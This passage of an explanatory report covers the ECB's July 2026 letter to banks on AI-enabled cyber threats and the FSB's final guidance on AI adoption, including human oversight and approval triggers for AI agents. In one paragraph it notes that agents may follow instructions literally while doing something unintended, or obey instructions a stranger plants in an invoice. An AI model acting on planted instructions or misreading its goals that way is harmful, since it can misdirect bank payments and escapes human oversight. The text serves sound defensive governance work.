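A written policy would answer several of these questions, but test results and drill times are much better evidence that the controls work. Regulators also asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they use agents in cyber defence, so the bank needs a list of its models and their origins.

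All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment. Khaleej Times also reports that regulators are still gathering information and aren't yet telling banks what to do. One person said supervisors have asked euro zone banks to map their use of AI, including at outside suppliers, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms.

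On 7 July 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises directly. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, which had to include concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Claudia Buch chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, which will compare the plans and tell banks what it finds.

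Buch's letter is mainly about criminals who use AI to find and exploit software flaws. It is not a set of rules for banks' own agents, but many of the same measures apply. An annex suggests least privilege, segmentation, comprehensive logging, continuous checks on service accounts, regularly tested recovery arrangements, and exercises that simulate very fast attacks and failures at suppliers. In one passage, she also wants banks to review their risk limits to reflect their internal use of advanced models and their indirect exposure to them. The annex's specific actions are suggestions, but the letter is based on DORA, whose requirements are binding.

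### The FSB's final guidance

The FSB published the final version of its guidance on 15 October 2026. It has 12 practices, and DIGIT lists them all. The first four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The next six concern individual AI systems, from risk assessment through selection, data, explainability and performance to human oversight. The last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers.

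None of the FSB's practices is binding. Firms can adapt them to their size and risks, and the FSB expects more from large institutions and from those that use AI in critical functions. The June draft makes clear that following the practices doesn't excuse a firm from national law. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless thought the draft likely to influence supervisory practice, and recommended that firms compare their own governance with it.

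The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. CNA reports three main changes:

| Subject | June draft | October final version |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Appropriate to the system's importance, risk and autonomy | More intensive oversight is critical for higher-risk uses |
| Approval | Define which actions are prohibited or need a person's approval | Set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
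| How to think of agents | Adapt staff controls to treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |

The final version also has more on documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT.

Dropping the comparison with employees was sensible because controls on staff assume that a person understands what a rule is for and can be held responsible for breaking it. An agent may follow the wording of its instructions and still do something its developers never intended, or it may follow instructions that a stranger has put in an invoice.

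The change on approval is smaller than it looks because the draft already recommended human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, and audit trails. A bank that had built those controls would mainly need to write down the triggers for approval and have software enforce them. The example bank already has two triggers: a payment over $2,500 and the first payment to a changed account.
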